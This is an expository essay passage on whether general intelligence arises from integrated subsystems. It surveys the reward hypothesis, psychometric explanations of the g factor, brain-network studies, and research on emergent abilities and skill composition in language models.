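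AlphaZero is good evidence that one goal can integrate many abilities within a game, but weaker evidence about general intelligence. Although the same method also mastered chess and shogi, AlphaZero trained separately for each game, so this was not transfer. Its engineers had also given it two main parts that constantly exchanged results, a neural network that evaluated positions and a search procedure that looked ahead. The single goal shaped what the network learned, but the engineers had already decided how the two parts would connect. Silver and colleagues say their hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so it doesn't conflict with the composition claim.

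Critics have asked what the hypothesis rules out. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague as to be "almost meaningless", and complains that Silver and colleagues mostly show that known abilities are consistent with it. Almost anything the squirrel does well, for example, could count as serving its hunger. A stronger test would be to train an agent on one reward and see whether broad abilities appear that nobody had trained separately. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and a defender could always ask for more.

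In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) denies that reward maximisation explains abilities such as perception, language and imitation. He compares the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour through histories of reward and punishment. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) object to combining all objectives into one number and favour rewards with several components, so that an agent can keep different objectives separate.

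An online essay, also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, makes the objection that bears most directly on subsystems. Its character Ned goes camping in the outback, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If this unpleasant experience trained his whole brain, he would become less keen on camping, which is what we would want. But he would also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognise a spider. The essay concludes that brains must do a lot of processing that the main reward signal doesn't train.

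A defender could reply that accurate vision still serves reward in the long run, because people who fail to recognise spiders eventually get bitten. That is plausible, but it concerns the goal of the whole system, not the signal that trains each part. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to pursue its reward through subgoals such as learning a model of the world. If Ned's brain works this way, it could have one overall goal and still need a perceptual subsystem that learns by different rules from the one that chooses his holidays.

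### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply the argument to language models. They acknowledge that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and that this "sweeping level of generality" came from human data. But they expect superhuman abilities to come mainly from agents that learn from their own experience.

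This history fits Sutton's case for general methods better than it fits the claim about reward. The models first became broadly competent by predicting text, and training with rewards came later. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning is behind the newer "reasoning" models. Researchers can't tell which principle explains the range of a model trained in both ways unless they compare it with versions trained in only one.

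In June 2025, Sutton was still contrasting language models with a baby who learns by crawling around and examining its toys. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that the models could not generate new knowledge through experience. The contrast is weaker for models that practise problems and receive rewards for correct solutions, but a model that stops learning after training still differs from a baby.

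In the blog post *Entry #3*, Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing serious technical problems and using speculative language. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to another blog post, *Era of Experience* (2026), the company's first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars.

### What a universal intelligence score leaves open

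A high score would be strong evidence of broad competence, because the measure covers every computable environment, including ones the agent's designers never considered. Agents that learn quickly within each environment also score higher. Unlike François Chollet's later measure of learning efficiency, the measure does not adjust for an agent's prior experience.

The score depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter considered the objection that a gigantic look-up table could appear intelligent by storing a response to every situation, and replied that they did not care how an agent achieved its results. Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table could score as close to AIXI as you like by storing AIXI's early moves for every possible history and then repeating one action forever. This works because later rewards count for less in their version of the measure.

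The table contains no subsystems that exchange results, so a high score doesn't logically require integration. But nobody could build the table, because with ten possible observations at each step, it would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries to cover 100 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A physical machine that scored as well would have to reuse compact rules across many situations, which may favour shared subsystems. Researchers would need to look inside the machine, or cut some of its connections, to find out whether it had them.

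Universal intelligence also has no value at which an agent becomes general. Researchers could choose a threshold, but changing the reference machine could move agents across it. Even a sudden jump in an agent's score might mean little. Leike and Hutter describe a case in which one environment carries 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there earns either full reward forever or none. Every agent that always opens with the same move then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and an agent could go from one range to the other by changing only that move.

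Like an average score, the total can also hide differences in breadth. In the original table, an agent that earned about 0.57 in each of the three environments would have the same total as the specialist, 0.5.

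## Why human abilities rise together

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. There are at least four explanations of this pattern, and some involve no interaction between specialised parts. The pattern would support the claim that general intelligence emerges from integrated subsystems if the general factor, *g*, came from such parts working together.

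### One common cause

Charles Spearman (1904) proposed in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* that every test draws on one general ability, *g*, plus a specific ability that no other test uses. The specific abilities are independent of one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from *g*.

On this theory, the correlation between two tests is the first test's correlation with *g* multiplied by the second's. If vocabulary correlates with *g* at 0.9 and arithmetic at 0.8, they should correlate with each other at 0.72. Researchers can check the theory without measuring *g* directly. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same result for all three splits, because each product includes every test's correlation with *g* once.

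The invented scores of Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve fail this check. Vocabulary with arithmetic (0.8) times rotation with memory (0.5) is 0.40, but the other two pairings give 0.28 and 0.18. With only five people, these differences could be due to chance. In a large sample, they would mean that *g* alone could not explain the correlations. Real test batteries also depart from Spearman's pattern, since two memory tests usually correlate more strongly than their links with *g* would predict. Psychologists therefore now place several broad abilities between *g* and the individual tests.

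Spearman later speculated that *g* was a kind of mental energy. David Geary updated this idea in 2019, suggesting that people differ in how well their mitochondria supply their cells with energy. A better supply could help every part of the brain. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence* (Savi, van der Maas and colleagues, 2020) objects that a limit on energy matters only if mental work reaches it. The paper adds that higher-level processes may also affect mitochondria, and that nobody has identified the single factor more than a century after Spearman's paper.

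### Many small elements

In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that Spearman's pattern could appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because they share some elements.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent, equally important elements, and people vary in the strength of each one. If each element has a variance of 1, scores on a test that adds up 500 of them have a variance of 500. A second test also uses 500 elements, chosen at random, so about 250 of them are also in the first test. The two scores vary together only because of these shared elements, so their covariance is 250. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, or 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

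The same steps work for any number of elements, *N*. If the tests use fractions *p* and *q* of the elements, their variances are *pN* and *qN*, and they share about *pqN* elements:

r ≈ *pqN* ÷ √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

A test that uses 80% of the elements and one that uses 20% would therefore correlate at about √0.16, or 0.4.

Because √(*pq*) equals √*p* times √*q*, the tests correlate as if each had a fixed correlation with a general ability. Spearman's check would give the same result under either theory, apart from random variation in which elements the tests share. A statistician who analysed the scores would find a general factor, but it would reflect only that some people have more strong elements than others.

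In Thomson's model, the elements add their strengths together without exchanging results, so a positive manifold can arise from aggregation alone. The existence of *g* therefore can't establish the connection claim by itself.

Thomson's theory also has difficulties. A test that correlates with *g* at 0.8 would have to use 64% of the mind's elements, which is hard to believe of a short set of shape puzzles. Random sampling also suggests that losing any group of elements would lower all scores slightly, but some brain injuries affect little besides face recognition.

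### Overlapping processes

In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway keep the idea of overlap but drop the random sampling. They argue that most tests need the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding intermediate results. Each test also needs processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes.

In their theory, strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose someone's executive processes succeed on 50% of the problems in a test, and their number skills succeed on 90% of the arithmetic problems. If the two succeed or fail independently, the person solves 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of the arithmetic problems. Even perfect number skills would raise this only to 50%. If the person's spatial skills succeed on 90% of the rotation problems, they also solve 45% of those, because the same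 executive processes limit both scores.

Another person has the opposite profile, with executive processes that succeed 90% of the time and number skills that succeed half the time. This person also solves 45% of the arithmetic problems. Weak number skills don't affect rotation, though, so with spatial skills that succeed 90% of the time, this person solves 81% of the rotation problems. Weak executive processes lower every score, so differences in them would make all the scores correlate in a large group.

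Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a summary of these correlations, not a cause. A price index similarly summarises changes in many prices but doesn't cause them. In their theory, tests of reasoning about unfamiliar material correlate so strongly with *g* because they make the heaviest demands on executive processes.

Process overlap comes closer to integration than Thomson's theory does, because several processes have to work together on each problem. But a shared bottleneck can produce the same correlations without integration. For example, many copies of a program might each use a dispatcher to send requests to specialist modules. If some dispatchers misclassified more requests than others, their copies would do worse at chess, translation and route planning, even though no module used another's results.

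### Abilities that help one another grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted a model from ecology in which the growth of one species can help another. In their mutualism model, abilities help one another grow during childhood. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, which gives her practice in reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words. As Simpson-Kent, Fried and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bridging Brain and Cognition*, abilities that were only weakly correlated at first could develop a positive manifold, a pattern in which they all correlate positively with one another.

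The growth equation for ability *i* is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability *j*

- xᵢ is the current level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others, which depends on the child's genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* supports ability *i*.

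The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit. The second adds the support from other abilities.

Growth stops when the two parts sum to zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability settles at its own limit plus the support it receives. For all the abilities together, this is x = K + Mx, which rearranges to:

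x = (I − M)⁻¹K

Here x is the list of final levels, K is the list of limits, M is the table of support values, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The solution holds as long as the support is weak enough for growth to stop. For two abilities that support each other equally, the support value must be below 1.

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning support each other with a strength of 0.5, and a child has limits of 12 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning. Her vocabulary settles at 20, which is 12 plus half of 16, and her reasoning settles at 16, which is 6 plus half of 20. If both limits had been 6, both abilities would have settled at 12. The six extra points in her vocabulary limit therefore raised her vocabulary by eight points and her reasoning by four.

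This spillover creates a correlation even if the limits themselves are unrelated. With mutual support of *m*, the equilibrium levels are:

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) ÷ (1 − m²)
x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁) ÷ (1 − m²)

If K₁ and K₂ are independent across children and have the same variance, the covariance of the two levels is proportional to 2*m* and the variance of each is proportional to 1 + *m*². The correlation is therefore 2*m* ÷ (1 + *m*²). Support of 0.5 gives a correlation of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and support of 0.1 gives 0.2 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.2.

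Weak support between abilities can have a large effect when there are many of them, because each ability also supports the others indirectly. Two abilities that support each other at a strength of 0.08 correlate at only 0.16, while ten abilities that all support one another at that strength correlate at about 0.58.

The model proves that a positive manifold can arise without a common cause, but it doesn't rule one out. Good nutrition or schooling might raise all of a child's limits together, in which case the limits would already correlate and mutual support would strengthen the pattern. A person's scores could also reflect both shared executive processes and years of mutual support.

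Mutualism requires the parts to interact, but over years of development, which makes it closer to transfer than to integration. Vocabulary and reasoning could help each other grow without exchanging results while a person solves a problem. In the equation, removing the support would lower the child's abilities from 20 and 16 to 12 and 6. This would be a clean test, but nobody can run it on a child.

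### Testing mutualism over time

Much of the early evidence came from people who took the tests only once. Simpson-Kent and colleagues cite two analyses of a standard adult intelligence test, with 1,800 and 1,112 people, in which a network of directly linked abilities fitted the scores better than a model with a general factor. They warn against choosing between the theories on fit alone and point out that testing a theory about growth requires data from the same people at different ages.

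Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) collected such data for *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning*. They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than either a model with one general factor or a model in which reasoning builds knowledge but not the reverse.

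Kievit and two other colleagues repeated the study in 2019 with 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times. They again found that each ability supported the other, more strongly than in the older group. We would expect this under mutualism, because younger children have more growing left to do.

These studies covered only two abilities and didn't change either one by experiment. A parent who talks a lot with a child might raise the child's vocabulary first and reasoning later, which could look like vocabulary improving reasoning.

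Training experiments avoid this problem, but their results have been less encouraging. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined results from 87 publications on working-memory training. They found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but found no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning or other distant skills. A supporter of mutualism could reply that a few weeks of computer exercises teach tricks for those exercises without changing the underlying ability, or that adults' abilities have little room left to grow. Both replies are plausible, but they make it harder to say what result would count against the theory.

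### A dedicated set of brain regions

Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked for the source of *g* in the brain. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, emphasizes the multiple-demand network, a set of regions mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes. These regions become active during many kinds of difficult tasks, whether they involve words, numbers or shapes. If people differ in how well this network works, those differences would affect nearly every test. The network could be something like Spearman's common cause, or the shared bottleneck of process overlap theory.

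Duncan argues that the network divides a complex task into simple steps and attends to one step at a time. He and his colleagues tested the idea in *Complexity and Compositionality in Fluid Intelligence* (2017), using puzzles that were trivial once split into parts. People with low scores on standard reasoning tests still did badly. When the researchers changed the layout to make the parts easier to see separately, the same people did much better. They could handle every part but had trouble finding the parts for themselves, whereas the usual picture of integration places the difficulty in putting results together.

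Brain injuries are close to an ablation experiment. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients with more damage to frontal and parietal regions of this network had lost more of their ability to reason about new problems. Damage elsewhere predicted this loss less well. This suggests that the regions contribute to reasoning rather than merely being active during it. It does not show that they are sufficient, since solving a puzzle about shapes also requires seeing the shapes.

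### The organisation of the whole brain

Aron Barbey takes a different view in *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2017), arguing that *g* comes from how the whole brain is organised and from its ability to rearrange its networks as tasks change. His theory gives a large role to small-world networks, which combine dense local clusters with short routes between distant regions.

Researchers measure this organisation by representing the brain as a network of connected regions. A region's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other. Four neighbours form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs are connected, the coefficient is 0.5. Global efficiency measures how short the routes are across the whole network. In the simplest version, it is an average over all pairs of regions, in which a directly connected pair counts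 as 1 and a pair two steps apart counts as ½. A small-world network scores fairly well on both measures. Connecting every region to every other would make the routes as short as possible, but it would require more wiring than the brain could support.

Barbey's group tested the theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2026). They used scans and test scores from 831 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data, and checked the results in 145 adults from a separate study, INSIGHT. One kind of scan traced the nerve fibres between brain regions, and another recorded brain activity while people rested. The researchers combined the two to estimate how well each connection could carry information (Petrova, *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human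 intelligence*, 2026).

They reported support for four predictions:

- **Distributed processing.** Models that used connections across the whole brain predicted *g* better than models confined to one network.
- **Weak, long-range connections.** In people with higher scores, the weak connections that predicted *g* covered longer distances. Barbey's theory holds that such links let distant regions communicate cheaply and are easy to adjust.
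- **Modal control.** People with higher scores had regions that were better placed to push the brain into states that are difficult to reach.
- **Small-world organisation.** Higher scores went with denser local clusters and shorter routes across the brain.

The same laboratory had earlier compared five theories of intelligence in 297 students and found that its own theory predicted *g* best, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: Network neuroscience theory best predictor of intelligence*.

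Both results count against the idea that one network contains everything relevant to *g*. They support integration less directly. A model of the whole brain can use information from every network, so its success shows that the relevant differences are widespread, but Thomson's independent elements, scattered across the brain, could produce the same result. According to The Debrief's *New Study Reveals Intelligence Doesn't Come From One Part of the Brain*, the general score accounted for nearly 59% of the variance. This was variance in the mental tests, so the figure describes how well *g* summarised the scores, not how well the brain scans predicted *g*.

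Ramsey Wilcox, who led the 2026 study, compares the brain's organisation to plumbing in an interview with Our Narratives, *How the brain's global organization, not any single region*. The layout of the pipes limits where water can flow, and turning a tap decides where it flows at a given moment. He argues that test scores correlate because every complex task depends on the same layout. If he is right, the layout is a common cause, as in Spearman's theory, but it works by connecting many parts, so a common cause and integration are two descriptions of the same thing.

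### Conflicting results from larger samples

Other groups have not found the predicted link with whole-brain organisation. Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, analysed four separate samples with more than 2,000 people in total. Neither global efficiency nor small-world organisation was significantly associated with *g* in any sample. Average clustering was significantly associated with *g* in two samples, but the correlations were only about 0.1, or about 1% of the variance in *g*.

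The idea had looked more promising in small studies. Metzen and colleagues trace it partly to an early study of 19 people, in which those with higher IQs had shorter routes between brain regions. Their own search for particular regions whose efficiency predicted *g* also gave inconsistent results. No more than 7% of those regions were the same across different scans of the same sample.

A still larger study reached a similar conclusion about the whole brain but found links between *g* and individual regions. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes how Molloy, Sripada and their colleagues examined 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, then repeated the analysis in 847 adults. Their nine whole-brain measures had no meaningful relationship with *g*, individually or combined. In the children, however, 15 of 16 measures of individual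 regions were related to it. Stronger connections between a region and its local community were associated with higher scores in some regions, such as the cerebellum, and lower scores in others, a pattern that a whole-brain average would hide.

The researchers also built a model from all 87,000-plus connections between regions, and it predicted *g* best. The regional measures captured 36–39% of its predictive power. So the connections contain information about *g* that a single number for efficiency or small-world organisation seems to lose.

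The disagreement with Barbey's group is more likely to come from how the teams mapped the brain's network than from differences between participants, since Metzen, Molloy and Wilcox all used participants from the Human Connectome Project. Metzen's and Molloy's teams connected regions whose activity rose and fell together at rest, while Wilcox's team also used the nerve fibres between regions. These methods can produce different shortest routes through the same brain. Resting scans may also miss changes that happen when people start solving a problem.

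Scans of nerve fibres alone do show a relationship with *g*. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a preprint covering nearly 39,000 people in three groups, reports associations throughout the brain. In the strongest cases, a difference of one standard deviation in a connection measure went with a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in *g*, which is about as large as the association with brain size. Long-range connections within each hemisphere were especially important. But the measure with the strongest results estimates the number of fibres between regions. People with more fibres everywhere might score higher however those fibres are arranged, so these results don't separate the effect of how connections are organised from the effect of how many there are.

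### What the control measures measure

Barbey's theory also distinguishes two ways a region can steer the brain. Average controllability is how well input to a region can move the brain into states that take little energy to reach, and modal controllability is how well it can move the brain into states that take a lot. Barbey linked the easy-to-reach states to crystallised intelligence, the use of existing knowledge, and the hard-to-reach states to fluid intelligence, the solving of unfamiliar problems. Recalling a word should need only a familiar state, while solving a new puzzle may need an unusual one.

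*Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (Ng, Feusner and Hawco, 2026) tested Barbey's theory with 945 people from the Human Connectome Project. It measured fluid intelligence with a pattern-completion test and crystallised intelligence with a picture-vocabulary test. Under the theory, modal controllability should be the better predictor of fluid intelligence, and average controllability the better predictor of crystallised intelligence. Instead, the two measures predicted each kind of intelligence almost equally well, and both predicted *g* better than they predicted either kind.

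A much simpler measure, the total strength of a region's connections, did about as well. This is partly because, in the standard method, both controllability measures depend almost entirely on the sum of the squares of a region's connection strengths. When Ng and colleagues averaged each region's values across people, connection strength correlated with both measures at more than 0.9 in absolute value in their maps of changing brain activity. The correlation was only moderate when they compared different people's values for the same region, so the measures are not complete duplicates.

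This weakens the modal control evidence from Wilcox's team. People with higher *g* may differ in how strongly certain regions connect, and that will change their measured control whether or not those regions steer brain activity. *Relative Strength Variability Measures for Brain Structural Connectomes* notes that many measures of brain networks correlate highly with one another, so support for several predictions may be weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

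Ng and colleagues also found some evidence that fits Duncan's view. They sorted changing brain activity into six recurring patterns of connection, and in two of them the regions that predicted *g* overlapped significantly with the multiple-demand network. A dedicated network could largely organise difficult thinking and still depend on the rest of the brain for the information it uses.

### From differences between people to general intelligence

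All these correlations concern why some people score higher than others, not why people have general intelligence at all. Legs are essential for running, but a study of healthy runners would find no correlation between speed and number of legs, because every runner in it has two. Similarly, a connection that every healthy person has could be essential to general intelligence and never show up in a study of *g*.

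Something can also explain differences in scores without explaining generality. Suppose a company installs the side-by-side program, whose chess engine, translator and route planner never communicate, on 100 computers of different speeds. On timed tests, the faster computers would do better at all three tasks. The scores would form a positive manifold, and statisticians could extract a strong general factor from a system with no integration. If the company instead installed the integrated program on 100 identical computers, every copy would get the same scores. With no differences to correlate, there would be no general factor, even though each copy could answer the letter from Georgia.

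The volunteers in the Human Connectome Project were healthy adults who could already talk, plan and learn new tasks. Comparing them can reveal why some do these things somewhat better than others. To learn which brain parts and connections general intelligence requires, researchers need to study people in whom some are missing, such as patients with brain damage, or still developing, such as young children. For the same reason, a general factor in the scores of AI models may not show which components general intelligence requires.

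## Sudden gains when component skills combine

If general intelligence requires many skills at once, a system that acquires them one at a time might seem to change suddenly when it acquires the last one. Researchers have looked for such sudden changes in AI models of different sizes and at different points in training.

Some sudden gains result from arithmetic alone. If a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

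| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, while the chance of completing the task rises more than eightfold. The success rate climbs steeply because a single mistake ruins the whole task, not because *p* crosses a threshold. The climb is steeper for longer tasks. With three steps instead of ten, the success rate would rise from 51% to 97%.

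### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition concerns size, whereas emergence in the modest sense concerns parts and how they are organised. The paper gives dozens of examples. On a test covering 57 subjects, including law and history, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better. On a test of word meanings, GPT-3 scored no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected a flaw in its design, but PaLM, a later model of the same general type, beat chance at 540 billion.

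The thresholds also depended on how engineers trained the models. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 nor the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had done so. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, 4,567 + 8,765 is 13,332. A model that answers 13,342 has one digit wrong out of five, but it scores zero if the whole answer has to match. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If the digits are independent, they get the whole sum right about 3%, 33% and 77% of the time. Their average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, so the smallest model already gets half the digits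 right on average, even though it rarely gets a whole sum right.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications in roughly this way, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. Small tests had also made the improvement look more sudden than it was, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems. When the researchers generated more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.

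They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match. The other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option. On a question with two options, a model's score would jump from 0 to 1 when its probability for the right option rose from 49% to 51%. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

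One reply is that people often need the whole task done correctly. If the letter-answering program places every chess piece correctly except one rook, its engine will analyse the wrong position. Partial credit can also be misleading. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one, so the digit-by-digit score treats them as equally good, although 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10.

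Some abrupt differences remain when the metric changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that had learned addition from different random starting points, and found that their results on longer sums fell into two clusters even under a continuous score. The average over many such models could rise smoothly as more of them reached the better cluster, even though few scored in between. Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the reported jumps, but a smooth average doesn't prove that each model learned smoothly.

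### Learning shapes, colours and sizes

Wei and colleagues suggested building an artificial task out of smaller ones and tracking how performance on each smaller task improved. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) did this with an image generator in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one property. The small blue triangle was the hardest of the missing combinations because it differed from every training picture in at least two properties.

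The generator learned rough shapes and sizes within four passes through the training pictures, but it drew almost everything in red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw the blue shapes that were missing from the training pictures but closest to them. Around the fortieth, it suddenly produced small blue triangles, which its slow learning of colour had delayed.

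Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If shape and size are both at 0.95 and colour is at 0.10, the product is 0.09. When colour reaches 0.95, the product jumps to 0.86, while the average of the three rises only from 0.67 to 0.95. The suddenness therefore came partly from the scoring, as in Schaeffer's examples, and a score that added the three properties rose smoothly during the same training run. Okawa and colleagues regard the smooth curve as the misleading one, which is reasonable for someone who needs all three properties to be right, as in a small blue triangle.

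They also give a formula for how long such combinations take to learn. If a model has probability *p* of learning each of *n* skills in any one period, and never forgets them, the probability that it has learned them all after *t* periods is:

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.1, a model is more likely than not to have a single skill after 7 periods, all ten skills after 26, and all of a hundred skills after 48. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills adds only about 20 periods, so a model that keeps learning could acquire many combinations of skills in a short time.

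The formula assumes that a model can combine skills as soon as it has learned them, but even the image generator could not always do this. When the researchers chose four training pictures that made the properties harder to separate, it drew triangles instead of circles, and further training on a missing combination did not fix the problem.

### Percolation

Lubana and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial language with a simple grammar and rules about which words could go together. For example, a man could walk but a telephone could not. They also trained it on narrower tasks, such as putting scrambled words back in order.

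The model began to write grammatical sentences within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together. Its ability to unscramble sentences jumped shortly afterwards. Its prediction error, a continuous measure, fell sharply at the same stages, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the sudden gains.

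The model took longer to learn which descriptions suited which things. Lubana and colleagues explain this delay with percolation theory, the mathematics of how random connections form clusters. If someone draws lines between random pairs of dots on a page, the lines at first create many small, separate clusters. Past a certain number of lines, the clusters rapidly merge into one that covers much of the page.

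In the language experiment, the dots are things and properties, and a line joins two that appeared together in the training data. Suppose the data include sentences about men walking, men being stoic and lawyers walking. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", so the model can infer that a lawyer might be stoic, even though no training sentence described one that way. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which is connected only to "telephone".

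The theory predicts a threshold at roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs. With 100 things and 400 properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs, and the large cluster begins to form at about 200 lines, or 0.5% of them. Four times as many properties would only double the number of lines needed. In the experiment, the point at which the model began to generalise about descriptions scaled with the square root of the number of properties, as predicted. Its accuracy then climbed to 30–35%, above the 20% it could have reached at most by memorising the pairs it had seen.

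The theory was less accurate for unscrambling, which requires the model to use its grammar and its knowledge of word pairs together. For sentences with descriptions, quadrupling the number of properties delayed that ability about eightfold instead of the predicted twofold, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. They could predict when the model would acquire a body of knowledge, but not when it would be able to use that knowledge in another task. Also, the large cluster consists of connected facts about the language, so it does not show that separate subsystems inside the model were exchanging results.

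### Do models combine the skills they already have?

A model might have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. Much of the recent evidence on this concerns reinforcement learning done after a model's initial training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this later training adds little that is new, because it favours solutions that the original model could already produce.

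*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a more optimistic conclusion by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. They trained models on individual functions, *f* and *g*, but not on the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). For example, if *g* doubles every letter of a word and *f* reverses the word, the combination turns "cat" into "ttaacc". Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn combinations they had not seen and combine functions in new settings.

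*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and arrange the calculations in new ways. They mastered balanced solutions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40, which splits into two short calculations, before deeper, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side, as in 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) = 28. Both solutions use four numbers and three operations, so the number of steps in a task may not be enough to predict how hard they are to combine.

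In other experiments, practising skills separately didn't teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each. A model that scored 69% on both and could combine them freely should solve about 48% of the problems that need both. But in almost all cases, models that had mastered both skills separately failed on these problems.

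*Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment that nearly isolates what a model needs, beyond the component skills, to learn to combine them. The task was a chain of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if the model's earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

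*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Researchers gave copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, either on single operations or on three-step chains, and then tested them on unfamiliar four-step chains. Training on single operations raised accuracy from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on chains raised it to 42.6%. The model learned from the chains how the output of one operation becomes the input of the next. Models trained only on three-step chains also became much better at the individual steps.

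These results fit together fairly well if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens a model's ability to combine skills and only sometimes creates it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when a model had room to improve and practised on problems at the edge of its ability. The range of a model's basic skills also matters. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compared two models that operate computers through typed commands, one with narrow basic skills and the other with broad ones. They scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the model with broader skills scored much higher afterwards. Training had largely preserved the basic skills and changed how the models used them.

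These experiments provide some of the clearest support so far for a limited version of the connection claim. A model can have the parts without the combined ability, and it can gain that ability by learning to pass results from one part to another. But the experiments test particular chains of known operations, which fall far short of general intelligence. They also don't show whether separate subsystems carry out the steps. Finding that out requires looking inside the model.

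### A stricter standard for emergence

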